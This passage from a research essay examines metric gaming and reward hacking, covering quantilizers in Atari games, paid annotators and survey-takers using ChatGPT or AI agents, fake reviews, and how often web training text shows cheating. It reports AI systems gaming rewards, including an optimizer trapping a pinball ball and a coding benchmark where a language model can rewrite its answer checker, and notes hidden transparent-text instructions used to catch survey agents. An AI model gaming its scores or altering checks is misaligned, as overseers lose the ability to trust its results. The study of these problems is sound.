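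It is also unclear which quantilizers Carey tested. His description of the methods gives values of *q* from 0.125 to 0.5, while the graph of the results has 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The graph is probably right, because he discusses the result for 0.01 in the text.

In Hopper, the people whose robots leaned forward also tended to do better on the true goal, so choosing the games with the most lean meant choosing good ones. Lean stopped indicating good play only when the optimizer increased it far beyond anything people did. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) later used this pattern to define reward hacking. A score is a proxy if it correlates with the true goal in ordinary behavior, and hacking occurs when optimizing the score breaks that correlation and produces worse results than the ordinary behavior did.

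In Mountain Car, stricter selection raised the score, but the car did worse at reaching the finish, probably because the score adds up over time. A game in which Carey lingered on the right-hand slope could outscore one in which he finished promptly, and a quantilizer would then learn from the slower game.

The pinball result is harder to interpret. Pinball is the only one of the three games in which the guarantee applies, because the trap can only lower the true score. Yet even the ordinary game score showed no clear trend as *q* fell. Too little data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of 380 games is only about four games, compared with 38 in Hopper.

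A quantilizer had done better in an earlier test that didn't involve people. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), programs moved around a grid with one faulty tile and one, two or four good ones. The faulty tile displayed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, while the good tiles were worth 0.9. An ordinary learning program got stuck on the faulty tile. The quantilizer earned far more true reward, and did much better with more than one good tile. This would be expected, because a quantilizer picks at random among the best-looking tiles, and the faulty one is half of the choices when there is one good tile and a fifth when there are four. A pinball quantilizer likewise needs plenty of high-scoring games in which nobody used the trap.

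### Imitators that played worse than chance

There is another reason to be careful with the pinball result, which is that imitators may simply have been bad at pinball. Kurin and colleagues trained programs on the first batch of recordings, using all the games or only the best, and then had each program play 100 games:

| Human games used for training | Program's average pinball score |
|---|---|
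| All | 8,823 |
| Top 50% | 11,216 |
| Top 25% | 24,351 |
| Top 5% | 17,775 |
| None (random moves) | 30,368 |

Random moves beat every program that had learned from people. Luck matters a great deal in this game, which makes the result less surprising. A reviewer at Indie Gamer Chick calls the game "little more than a slightly interactive screensaver" in *Video Pinball, Bumper Bash, and Midnight Magic (Atari 2600) Reviews*.

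Carey used more games and a somewhat different training method, so his programs may have played better. But if they played anywhere near this badly, they probably couldn't have kept a ball trapped, which takes a series of well-timed nudges. A program can fail to copy an exploit because it lacks the skill, so a more capable one trained on the same games might still copy it.

### How often people trapped the ball

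Carey doesn't report how often the human players used the trick, and Kurin and colleagues didn't count its uses. Carey also doesn't give the value of *λ*, so readers can't convert the players' penalties into time in the trap.

The recordings should contain the answer. The website stored every key a player pressed, and the same keys always produce the same game, so researchers can replay each game exactly and run Carey's detector on it. This data is unusual among the cases of gaming considered so far because players could not easily falsify a score, but any loophole they used is in the recording.

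Until somebody does the count, the scores are only weak evidence. Players had a reason to look for tricks, because the website showed progress bars comparing them with the best human player and with an AI system. Yet the 211 pinball games in the first batch lasted only two minutes on average, and the highest score was 67,150. Atari Compendium's *ATARI VCS/2600 Scoreboard* lists a human record of 91,862,206 points in about 12 hours. At that pace, a player would match the best score in the batch in about half a minute. Long traps were therefore probably rare among early players, although an expert may score much faster than a beginner from the same position. Carey's 380 games came from a later batch, which may have included better players.

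Milder versions of the trick are easier to find. The reviewer at Indie Gamer Chick once used nudges to keep the ball bouncing through a lane at the top of the table, which raised the lane's value from 3 to 9, but needed several games to get the ball into position. In January 2021, a member of an Atari forum ran a contest, *Squad Challenge Video Pinball Atari 2600* (Justin, 2021), on the game's hardest setting. Of the first six players to post scores, two got more than 200,000 and the other four got no more than 52,000. The leader, with 360,061, advised the others to master the nudge and concentrate on the two lanes at the top. The contest's rules banned cheating, but nobody objected to this advice, and another player had already described nudging as a skill to practice.

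A quantilizer that kept the top third of those six players would learn only from the two high scorers, at least one of whom relied on the top lanes. It is unknown whether either of them trapped the ball long enough to count as Carey's exploit.

The best AI players suggest that such selection leads to games that end only when time runs out. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that three leading programs had almost identical scores in Video Pinball because all of them were still playing when the 30-minute time limit ended the game. One of them was Rainbow, which Carey used as his optimizer and found trapping the ball.

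### Exploits in other recorded games

There are few counts of exploits in human gameplay, and recent experiments on reward hacking tend to use tasks in which the loophole is easier to identify. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tests a language model rather than human players. The model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle but can also rewrite the program that checks its answer. It has cheated if the check passes and the answer is wrong, so the researchers don't need a *λ* or a ball detector.

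The scoreboard at Atari Compendium offers more direct evidence of human play, although it covers only record scores. Its rules forbid glitches and scoring anomalies but allow "point-pressing", also called leeching, in which a player keeps collecting points from a favorable position instead of progressing through the game. The site labels a few records as having relied heavily on point-pressing. The Video Pinball record has no such label, but that doesn't prove the player avoided the technique.

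For a shooting game called Infiltrate, the site lists a score of 2,043,600 by a player who point-pressed by sitting in the lower-left corner and firing continuously. The best score without point-pressing is 100,250. If a developer collected recordings of Infiltrate and kept only the highest-scoring ones, a single player who had discovered this tactic could supply most of the training data.

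## Paid annotators who cut corners on AI training data

The people who write and grade training data for language models, usually called annotators, are paid for it, unlike the pinball players Kurin and colleagues recorded, who played for fun and earned no money for a high score. Annotators' employers decide whom to keep partly by measuring how fast they work and how often they agree with colleagues, so annotators have much the same reasons to game those measures as the bankers at Wells Fargo had to game theirs.

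Some annotators write demonstrations, which are example questions with the answers an ideal assistant would give. Others grade a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the ones with high grades. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a former journalist who did both for Mercor, a company that sells training data. She had to install monitoring software on her computer. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging an answer. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it. The company canceled the project within days, and she moved to one where workers graded real conversations with a chatbot. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has a similar project, in which contractors read what people have typed into ChatGPT.

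### How an annotator can game each check

Employers pay annotators by the hour or by the task. Paying by the task rewards speed, especially when the rate is low. The Tynan Files, a newsletter, quotes a report that Filipino freelancers for the data company Scale AI went from earning $10 per task on some projects to less than a cent. Hourly pay rewards slowness, so an employer may set a time limit, and an annotator who can't check a fact within the limit may guess. Employers also treat very fast work as suspicious. An annotator can avoid suspicion by pasting in an answer and leaving the page open for a few minutes.

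An agreement check compares an annotator's grades with other people's grades for the same answers. Suppose careful graders prefer the longer of two answers 70% of the time, and the employer drops anyone who agrees with colleagues less than 65% of the time. A grader who always picks the longer answer without reading either would keep the job by agreeing with careful colleagues 70% of the time, while one who flips a coin would agree only 50% of the time and be dropped.

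Employers can also hide test questions among the real ones. If each test question offers two answers and a worker has to get at least four out of five right, someone who guesses will pass 19% of the time. With 20 test questions and the same 80% pass mark, that falls to 0.6%. But test questions take work to prepare, so employers may be tempted to reuse them, and workers can then share the answers. Some test questions are easy to spot. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* gives the example "All my friends are mermaids", which a respondent can answer correctly before clicking through everything else at random.

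There is much better evidence about a simpler way to save effort, which is to have an AI write the answer.

### Summaries written by ChatGPT

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) is a website where researchers and companies hire people for small tasks. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid MTurk workers $1 per summary to condense the abstracts of medical papers into about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They expected each summary to take four minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. A worker who got each summary from ChatGPT in 30 seconds would earn $120 an hour.

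Other workers had summarized the same abstracts before ChatGPT existed, so those summaries were certainly written by people. The researchers trained a classifier on 128 of them and 320 summaries from ChatGPT, and it was right 99% of the time on summaries it hadn't seen. Of 46 new summaries by 44 workers, it flagged 21 (46%) as ChatGPT's with an ordinary cutoff and 15 (33%) with a stricter one. The workers' keystrokes, which the classifier didn't use, supported the stricter result. The classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting, and it flagged 10 of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original. With only 46 summaries, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 61%.

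In a larger study that July, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the task to 168 people on Prolific, a similar website aimed at researchers. They again estimated that about a third of the summaries came from an AI. Nobody had told these workers not to use AI, so this isn't a rate of cheating, and the researchers warn against treating it as one.

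They then randomly divided another 720 people into nine groups. Some groups received a direct request not to use AI, and some saw the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy and paste. These are the results for four of the groups:

| Request not to use AI | Abstract shown as | AI use estimated by classifier | AI use admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Direct | Text | 24.0% | 3.0% |
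| None | Image | 21.5% | 10.4% |
| Direct | Image | 15.9% | 6.6% |

The 24.0% is the best estimate here of how many people cheated when it was easy, since they had received a clear request and could still paste the text into a chatbot. The request on its own made little difference to estimated use, and with about 80 people in each group, the small drop could be chance. Admitted use fell by four-fifths, so the request may have discouraged confessions more than it discouraged AI use. The lower estimates in the table probably include some honest work, because in the first July study the classifier flagged 9% of the summaries by people who hadn't copied any text.

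### AI-written answers since 2025

Careless answers were a problem before chatbots. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* cites a Pew Research Center finding that as many as 4% of responses to online polls came from low-quality participants. MTurk workers once did well on attention checks, at least when researchers screened them first. In *Online panels in social science research*, 90% of screened workers passed all four checks. In a later comparison, *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, MTurk workers passed an average of 2.28 out of three checks, while Prolific workers passed 2.79. The two studies used different checks, so harder questions could partly explain the fall on MTurk.

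By the summer of 2025, suspected AI use was far more common on MTurk than on Prolific. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both websites. They suspected AI use if participants copied a question and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. All the participants had approval ratings above 98%, meaning that earlier employers had accepted nearly all their work. *Assessing construct reliability through open-ended survey response analysis* cites research that found this rating, which is meant to identify careful workers, ineffective for improving data quality.

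The 83.7% figure is a share of accounts, and fewer people may have been behind them. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which could mean a few people ran many accounts.

When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another 51 MTurk workers, the minimum estimate of AI use fell to 27.5%. But some workers took other shortcuts instead. Of the 51, 29.4% now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy, and nearly 14% sent no keystroke data, apparently because they had tampered with the survey's code. On Prolific, suspected AI use fell from four people in 50 to none with a polite request, which is encouraging, but the change is too small to rule out chance.

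Some participants now delegate the whole survey to an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 ways of detecting agents and kept the five that worked best. One was to hide an instruction in transparent text, which an agent can read but a person can't see. When the researchers gave the survey to 211 people in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% (Prolific) to 41% (MTurk).

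The in-person failure rate of 2.4% can be used to correct the online rates for people who fail without using an AI agent. The formula for the share of losing coin-flippers who lied, with the 2.4% in place of the chance of a win, puts the share of agents at about 40% on MTurk and 4% on Prolific. This assumes that every agent fails and that online participants otherwise behave like those in the room. Prolific's failure rate was close enough to the in-person rate that its true share of agents could be zero. People at home may also fail by pasting text, which would make both estimates too high. The tests can miss people who only use AI to improve their own answers, so the 40% is compatible with Xu and Malkin's much higher figure. Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers at the end of July 2026.

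Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) report in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. This is best read as an upper limit on AI use there, since people also copy text for innocent reasons. But some answers were recognisably written by AI, including one that contained the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

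Surveys aren't usually training data, but researchers use the same websites to collect both. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, questioned 100 researchers who had paid people online to write text, 38 of them to train models. Of the 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. Most of the 44 excluded the answers or labeled them, but six had included some without any special treatment. The 44% is a share of researchers and says little about the share of answers, and those who saw none may not have looked. (The researchers analyzed 155 responses in all, including some from people without such experience, and nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

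### Spam at Scale AI and dismissals on OpenAI's projects

There are no comparable measurements from inside the companies that supply the leading AI developers. The public information comes mostly from leaked documents and anonymous workers.

*The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarizes a 2025 report by the magazine Inc. on Bulba Experts, a Scale AI project for Google that was supposed to employ specialists. According to internal documents, contributors flooded the project with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. A former manager said that Scale had once assigned 800 spammers to one team and that there weren't enough people to track them down. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid, and that some whom the company caught disguised their location to return.

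A Scale spokesperson said that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can receive a lot of spam and filter most of it out. Neither gives the share that reached Google. That share can't be calculated from the figure of 800 spammers either, because it isn't clear how many people worked on the project, though Fast Company Middle East reports that Scale's main platform, Outlier, paid tens of thousands of contributors in roughly a year.

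Checking contributors' qualifications helps only if the person who passed the check does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which people with American or European accounts hire someone in another country to do the tasks and split the pay with them. The substitute may do the tasks well, but the employer's record of who did them is false. Employers also accuse the wrong people. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* covers a Business Insider investigation of publicly accessible Scale documents that marked some contractors as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned".

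Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that several contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone confirmed to have done it. As at Wells Fargo, the dismissals include only the people the employer caught.

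Reviewers on these projects are told not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and not to tell workers what made them suspicious. They look for repetitive words, telltale punctuation and very quick work. Speed may be a poor clue. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes and everyone else about six, though the difference could be chance. Judging by style also has limits, as two researchers who read the answers considered 11 of the 46 flagged participants genuine and suspected six whom the other evidence had cleared.

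### Imitated answers and careless grades

An annotator who cuts corners on a demonstration affects a model differently from one who cuts corners on grades, because the model learns to imitate the demonstration's content. That content isn't necessarily bad. In Veselovsky and colleagues' July experiments, the summaries that the classifier flagged kept more of the essential keywords from the original abstracts than the others did (40% compared with 31%), but they were also much more alike. A developer who pays for human writing and gets ChatGPT's will train a model that writes more like ChatGPT, with less variety than people would have supplied.

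The answers can also misrepresent what people think. When Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other 153 participants. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and MTurk participants rated it far more acceptable than in-person participants did (2.33 against 0.86). After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a detection test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person average. A model trained on the unfiltered answers would therefore learn to overstate how acceptable people find this kind of cheating.

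Careless grades change what developers reward. How much harm they do depends on whether the errors cancel out. Suppose a model has written two answers, and the longer one contains an error so subtle that careful graders choose the correct answer only 60% of the time. If 20% of the graders are not careful, the result depends on what they do instead:

| What the other 20% of graders do | Grades in favor of the correct answer |
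|---|---|
| Grade carefully too | 60% |
| Choose at random | 58% |
| Try to choose the worse answer | 56% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 48% |

Graders who choose at random weaken the signal, but it still favors the correct answer. Even the saboteurs don't reverse it, because they find the error as hard to spot as everyone else. But graders who share a shortcut reverse the signal, so the developer rewards the longer, wrong answer. They are also the graders who passed the agreement check in the earlier example.

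There is little direct evidence about careless grading. One contractor told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst, and doubted that it mattered much because there were hundreds of other graders. The calculation suggests this is a reasonable guess about one saboteur, but it doesn't apply to a shortcut that many graders use. Relying on an AI's suggestions could be such a shortcut. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites an experiment in which annotators saw a language model's suggested labels before choosing their own, and became less accurate when the model was wrong. If graders adopt a model's mistakes, developers will reward the next model for repeating them. But the experiments on crowd workers counted AI-written answers, not careless grades, and none trained a model to measure the effect.

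When annotators cheat, the demonstrations they produce rarely show it. A summary pasted from ChatGPT reads like a summary, so a model that imitates it learns to summarize and doesn't learn that somebody broke a rule. Even if most of the annotators on a project cheated, the share of its documents that showed cheating could be close to zero. But if a developer used recordings of the annotators' screens to train a model to operate a computer, the recordings would show people copying a question into a chatbot and pasting back the answer. The model might also learn to hide cheating, because one participant in Xu and Malkin's survey pasted in an answer that included the words "Ask ChatGPT" and deleted them before submitting it.

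## How much web text shows or describes gaming

Much of the text that language models learn from in pretraining comes from web pages. Some of those pages report cheating or explain how to do it, and others exist only because somebody was gaming a measure, such as a hotel's star rating. Nobody seems to have published a count of such pages in any large public collection of web text. The closest figure comes from *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to label a million pages from a collection called FineWeb. The model labeled 3.3% of them as promoting, explaining or discussing illegal activity. That category includes smuggling and hacking, but it leaves out gaming that breaks no law, such as admitting a patient to a ward just to stop the clock on their waiting time.

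### How researchers built FineWeb

Companies often keep their training text secret, along with the way they chose it. FineWeb is public, and its makers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, documented every step. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they started from 96 snapshots of the web by Common Crawl, a public archive that has been running since 2007. They then cut the text down in stages (a token is a word or a fragment of one):

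| Stage | What it removes | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| First filters | Adult websites, pages not clearly in English, very repetitive or low-quality text | 36 trillion |
| Duplicate removal | Near-copies of a page within the same snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further filters | Placeholder text, pages with few full sentences or many repeated lines | 15 trillion |

The language filter has the largest effect. About 60% of documents fail it, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a later dataset made from those documents. Quality filters remove much of what remains. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes an earlier dataset whose filters FineWeb partly reuses, reports discarding 24% of the English documents for poor quality.

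Penedo and colleagues also designed three filters of their own. These drop a page if no more than 12% of its lines end with punctuation, if repeated lines contain at least a tenth of its characters, or if at least two-thirds of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. A page that repeats "cheap flights London" on forty separate lines without a full stop fails all three. The process doesn't check whether a page is true, so a well-written fake review passes.

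Search spam also turned up in Penedo and colleagues' first attempt to remove near-copies, which covered all the snapshots at once, starting with the newest. It removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, and the text that remained was worse than the text removed, with more ads and incoherent lists of keywords. This was presumably because good pages had stayed online and were removed as copies of pages in newer snapshots, while spam pages had disappeared sooner.

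Removing copies only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion, so each passage appeared about five times on average. A newspaper's account of a fraud trial can stay online for a decade and appear in dozens of snapshots, whereas a fake review drops out of later ones if the website finds and deletes it. This alone would probably make a count by document overrepresent exposed cheating.

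Developers may filter the text further. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only FineWeb's most educational pages, has relatively less about business, finance and law and more about teaching. It may therefore have fewer stories about banks and more about exams, though nobody has checked.

### Reports, instructions, condemnation and fakes

A count has to separate four kinds of text, because a model could learn something different from each:

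| Kind of text | Example | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | An article about a hotel that bought 200 reviews | That hotels do this, and what happened to one that did |
| Instructions | A post on how to buy reviews without getting caught | How to do it |
| Condemnation | An editorial that calls for heavier fines | That people disapprove |
| Gamed product | One of the 200 reviews | How to praise a hotel without having stayed there |

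Many pages belong in more than one row. Coverage of the Atlanta trials reported the cheating and usually condemned it, but the details about the razor blade and the lighter could also serve as instructions. A careful count would let a page have several labels, so the four shares would add up to more than the total.

Instructions for gaming a metric are often easy to find. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes black markets for Amazon and Google reviews that operate openly, often through Facebook, where sellers offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Readers can learn from these advertisements how to take part. The reviews that sellers buy this way are also examples of gaming, though they may look no different from reviews by satisfied customers.

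If a student buys an essay, hands it in and later uploads it to a website of sample essays, it reads like any other essay, just as an article from a paper mill reads like any other article. There seems to be no published estimate of how many such essays a web corpus contains.

### The closest published counts

Earlier studies of web text counted things other than gaming. Luccioni (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, searched Common Crawl for hate speech and sexual content. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) examined ten collections of training text for duplicates, personal information, toxic language and leaked test questions. *Organize the Web* (2025) introduced a system that sorts pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. The full list of these categories, given in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), includes "Crime & Law", "Spam / Ads" and "User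 Reviews" but has no category for cheating.

Mendu and colleagues come closest because they separated pages that promote a harm or explain how to do it from pages that merely discuss it. They labeled a million pages from each of three sources. These are their results for illegal activity:

| Source | Promotes or explains it | Reports or discusses it |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, unfiltered | 0.8% | 0.6% |
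| C4, an older filtered dataset | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| FineWeb | 0.9% | 2.4% |

The share of pages that discuss crime is four times as high in FineWeb as in the raw crawl, while the share that promotes or explains it is almost the same in both. Mendu and colleagues found that the filtered datasets had more news and legal pages and fewer shopping sites. Selecting for well-written text increases the share of journalism, including reports about crime.

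Few of the pages that promoted or explained illegal activity were about cheating. Smuggling made up 47% of those pages and hacking 33%. If those proportions hold for FineWeb, the other 20% comes to about 0.2% of its pages, and that includes guides to financial fraud along with other topics such as drug markets and publishing people's private details.

Counts of harmful text in general are even less useful here, because they don't show how many pages involve a falsified number. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), a classifier marked 5.5% of the text in a sample of Dolma 3, another open corpus, as harmful. Mendu and colleagues' total for FineWeb, across all their categories of harm, was 3.9% of pages, much of it sexual content or text about self-harm.

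### Fake reviews

Review websites publish counts of one kind of gaming, fake reviews. Tripadvisor, a travel website, judged 2.1% of the reviews it received in 2018 to be fake. The share was 3.6% in 2020, according to Tripadvisor's next report, and 4.4% in 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow. For 2024, Tripadvisor (2025) counted 2.7 million fakes among 31.1 million reviews, or 8.7%. More than half of those fakes came from businesses and their associates praising themselves.

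Trustpilot, which hosts reviews of all kinds of businesses, has also reported removing more reviews as fake. It removed 4.5 million in 2024, which was 7.4% of the total, according to 9colonne. In 2025 it removed 7.8 million out of 70 million, or 11%, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026).

These increases don't necessarily mean that people are writing more fakes. NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024* mentions that Tripadvisor had adopted a tougher policy and improved its detection. Staff at Yelp, another review website, removed 3% of the reviews from 2024 and 11% of those from 2025, according to Yelp's reports for those years. But the 11% includes reviews from accounts that Yelp closed for other violations, and Yelp closed more than twice as many accounts in 2025 as in 2024, mainly because of a scam involving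 fake airline phone support. Samantaray (2026), in *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*, reports that Google blocked or removed 292 million reviews in 2025 and published more than a billion. The blocked or removed reviews make up over a fifth of the total, but they include violations of any policy.

For training data, the important number is how many fakes the websites *missed*, because those are the ones that stay online for a crawler to copy. If a website removes a share *r* of all submissions, and this is a share *c* of the fakes, then

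share of published reviews that are fake = *r* × (1 − *c*) / (*c* × (1 − *r*)).

This assumes that the website never removes an honest review. With Trustpilot's 11%, the result depends almost entirely on *c*, which nobody knows:

| Share of fakes that the website catches | Fakes among the reviews left online |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 12.4% |

Trustpilot certainly misses some fake reviews. The British consumer organization Which? found a business on the site with 974 reviews and a score of 4.9 out of 5, where 91% of the five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed anything else. It also found a French review, posted by two reviewers within two days of each other, that translates as "This is a fake company and fake reviews. Five stars!!!" In March 2026, Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million over how authentic and representative its reviews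 are, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). Trustpilot disputes the findings.

A crawler can also copy a fake review before the website removes it. Of the fake reviews Tripadvisor identified in 2022, it stopped 72% before they appeared. The other 28%, about 1.2% of all submissions, were online for at least a while.

Converting any of these figures into a share of a corpus requires choosing what to count, as with Atlanta's schools. If 5% of reviews are fake and each web page displays 50 reviews, about 92% of pages will contain at least one fake. Counting by page would classify all of those pages as products of gaming, even though 95% of all reviews are honest.

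### How to make the count

A researcher who wanted to count gaming in FineWeb could draw 100,000 pages at random, have a language model flag those that show or describe it, and correct the result for the model's mistakes. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) gives a formula for this, which its authors applied to fake reviews:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

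Sensitivity is the share of real cases the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other pages it wrongly flags. Researchers often report specificity (100% minus the false-alarm rate) instead. The formula for the share of losing coin-flippers who lied is a special case in which the sensitivity is 100%.

Suppose the classifier flags 1,200 of 100,000 pages (1.2%), with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. The true share is then (1.2% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or about 0.25%, and about 1,000 of the flagged pages are false alarms. Small errors in the specificity change this estimate a lot. If the specificity is actually 99.2%, the true share doubles to about 0.5%, and if it is 98.8%, every flagged page could be a false alarm.

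False alarms could also inflate Mendu and colleagues' estimate that 0.9% of FineWeb pages promote or explain illegal activity. To test their labeling method, two experts read 491 pages and judged that 21 did so. The method found 77% of such pages, and 77% of its flags were correct. This implies about five false alarms among the other 470 pages, or 1%. The same rate across FineWeb would be enough to produce the entire 0.9%. FineWeb's false-alarm rate is probably much lower, because they deliberately filled the test set with pages on sensitive subjects, where mistakes are more likely. But a test set of this kind can't show how much lower.

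Classifiers built to filter training data are a poor choice for counting. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes scoring each page with two classifiers and keeping the less safe score, to miss as few unsafe pages as possible. This makes sense for a filter, since discarding a harmless page does little harm, but it produces more false alarms.

Having people check the results would be safer. Suppose they read 300 of the 1,200 flagged pages and find that 50 really involve gaming. That suggests about 200 among all the flagged pages, or 0.2% of the sample. They also need to read some unflagged pages to see what the classifier missed. If they read 3,000 and find nothing, the share among those pages could still be as high as 0.1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of finding no cases (0.999 to the 3,000th power). The true share would then be somewhere around 0.2% to 0.3%, a range of ten million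 pages in a corpus of ten billion.

This works for reports, instructions and condemnation, which a careful reader can recognize, but not for convincing fakes. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) describes a test in which half the texts were deceptive. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini flagged 7% of the deceptive texts and about 1% of the truthful ones. A smaller model trained for the task was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If GPT-4o-mini did equally well on reviews and 10% of them were fake, it would flag 1.6% of all the reviews. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the formula would correctly turn this back into 10%, but with a rate of 1.5%, it would give less than 2%.

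Review websites can use more than a review's text to detect fakes. Yelp, for example, posts alerts when many suspicious positive reviews come from a single internet address. A web corpus usually contains only the text, so this evidence is lost before training begins.

Researchers have enough computing power to label every page of a large web dataset for gaming. Penedo and colleagues ran their educational classifier over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb in 6,000 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a 24-trillion-token dataset in which a small model labeled every document by topic, format, complexity and quality. Somebody could add a label for gaming. But labeling every page removes only sampling error. A classifier that mislabels 1% of honest pages in a sample would still mislabel about 1% of them in the full corpus.

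### How conduct gets into text

Even a perfect count of pages would be a poor guide to how often people cheat. Suppose a school district has 10,000 classrooms, and teachers change students' test answers in 200 of them. Investigators catch 20 of the 200, and newspapers publish ten articles about each. The other 180 appear to have made remarkable progress, so one in ten of them gets a flattering article, compared with one in a hundred of the 9,800 honest classrooms.

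| Classrooms | Number | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated and caught | 20 | 200 |
| Cheated and not caught | 180 | 18 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 98 |

About 63% of the 316 articles describe cheating, although only 2% of classrooms cheated. A model trained on these articles would also learn too much from false successes, because 18 of the 116 flattering articles (16%) are about classrooms that cheated. Fewer than 2% of the classrooms that weren't caught had cheated, but their impressive results attract attention, as happened at Parks Middle School in Atlanta.

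A classifier would count the 200 articles about scandals and miss the 18 false successes. If a developer then deleted everything the classifier flagged, those 18 would remain, and readers could not recognize any cheating in the remaining text.

How much gaming reaches web text varies by activity. Rolling through a stop sign hardly ever makes the news, so text underrepresents it. Fake reviews are unusual because the cheating is itself text, so any that aren't removed add to the corpus without a journalist or investigator having to report them.

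### Rare stories about sales targets

As in the example of the refrigerator logs, a tiny corpus share can go with a high conditional rate. That rate can also vary a great deal with the kind of document. Suppose that a corpus of ten billion pages has 40,000 in which a salesperson is short of a target on the last day of the month:

| Kind of page | Pages | Salesperson cheats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
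| News and court documents | 20,000 | 19,000 | 95% |
| Fiction and personal stories | 8,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| Sales advice and company blogs | 12,000 | 240 | 2% |
| All | 40,000 | 23,240 | 58% |

The cheating appears in 0.0002% of the corpus but in 58% of the stories about this situation. A model continuing such a story could produce cheating in most cases if the opening reads like a news report, and hardly ever if it reads like a company blog. An AI sales assistant's instructions probably look more like the blog. This is only limited reassurance, because hidden cheating would also fall into the bottom category. For example, a salesperson who made up the last five orders would not mention it in a post about a record month.

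Random sampling can't measure these rates, because a sample of a million pages would contain only about four of the 40,000 stories. A researcher would have to search for the situation and then label how each story ends. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a search index of FineWeb, intended for finding problematic content, that could help. The search terms would have to describe the deadline and the missing sales but leave out words such as "fraud", which would return mostly stories about people who cheated.

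Nobody has done this for cheating, but Mendu and colleagues ran a related experiment on harmful text. They cut off 10,376 passages from web pages partway and had six models with no training beyond pretraining continue them. For illegal activity, 74% of the completed passages were labeled harmful when the opening already promoted it, compared with 2% when the opening was harmless. The 74% is inflated because the labels covered the opening and the continuation together, so a passage with a harmful opening could be labeled harmful even if the model continued it innocently. The researchers also chose cutoff points where a harmful continuation seemed most likely. Still, pages that promote illegal activity make up less than 1% of the web text they examined, so the corpus share alone would have been a very poor predictor of what these models wrote.

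## Experiments on whether training text makes models cheat

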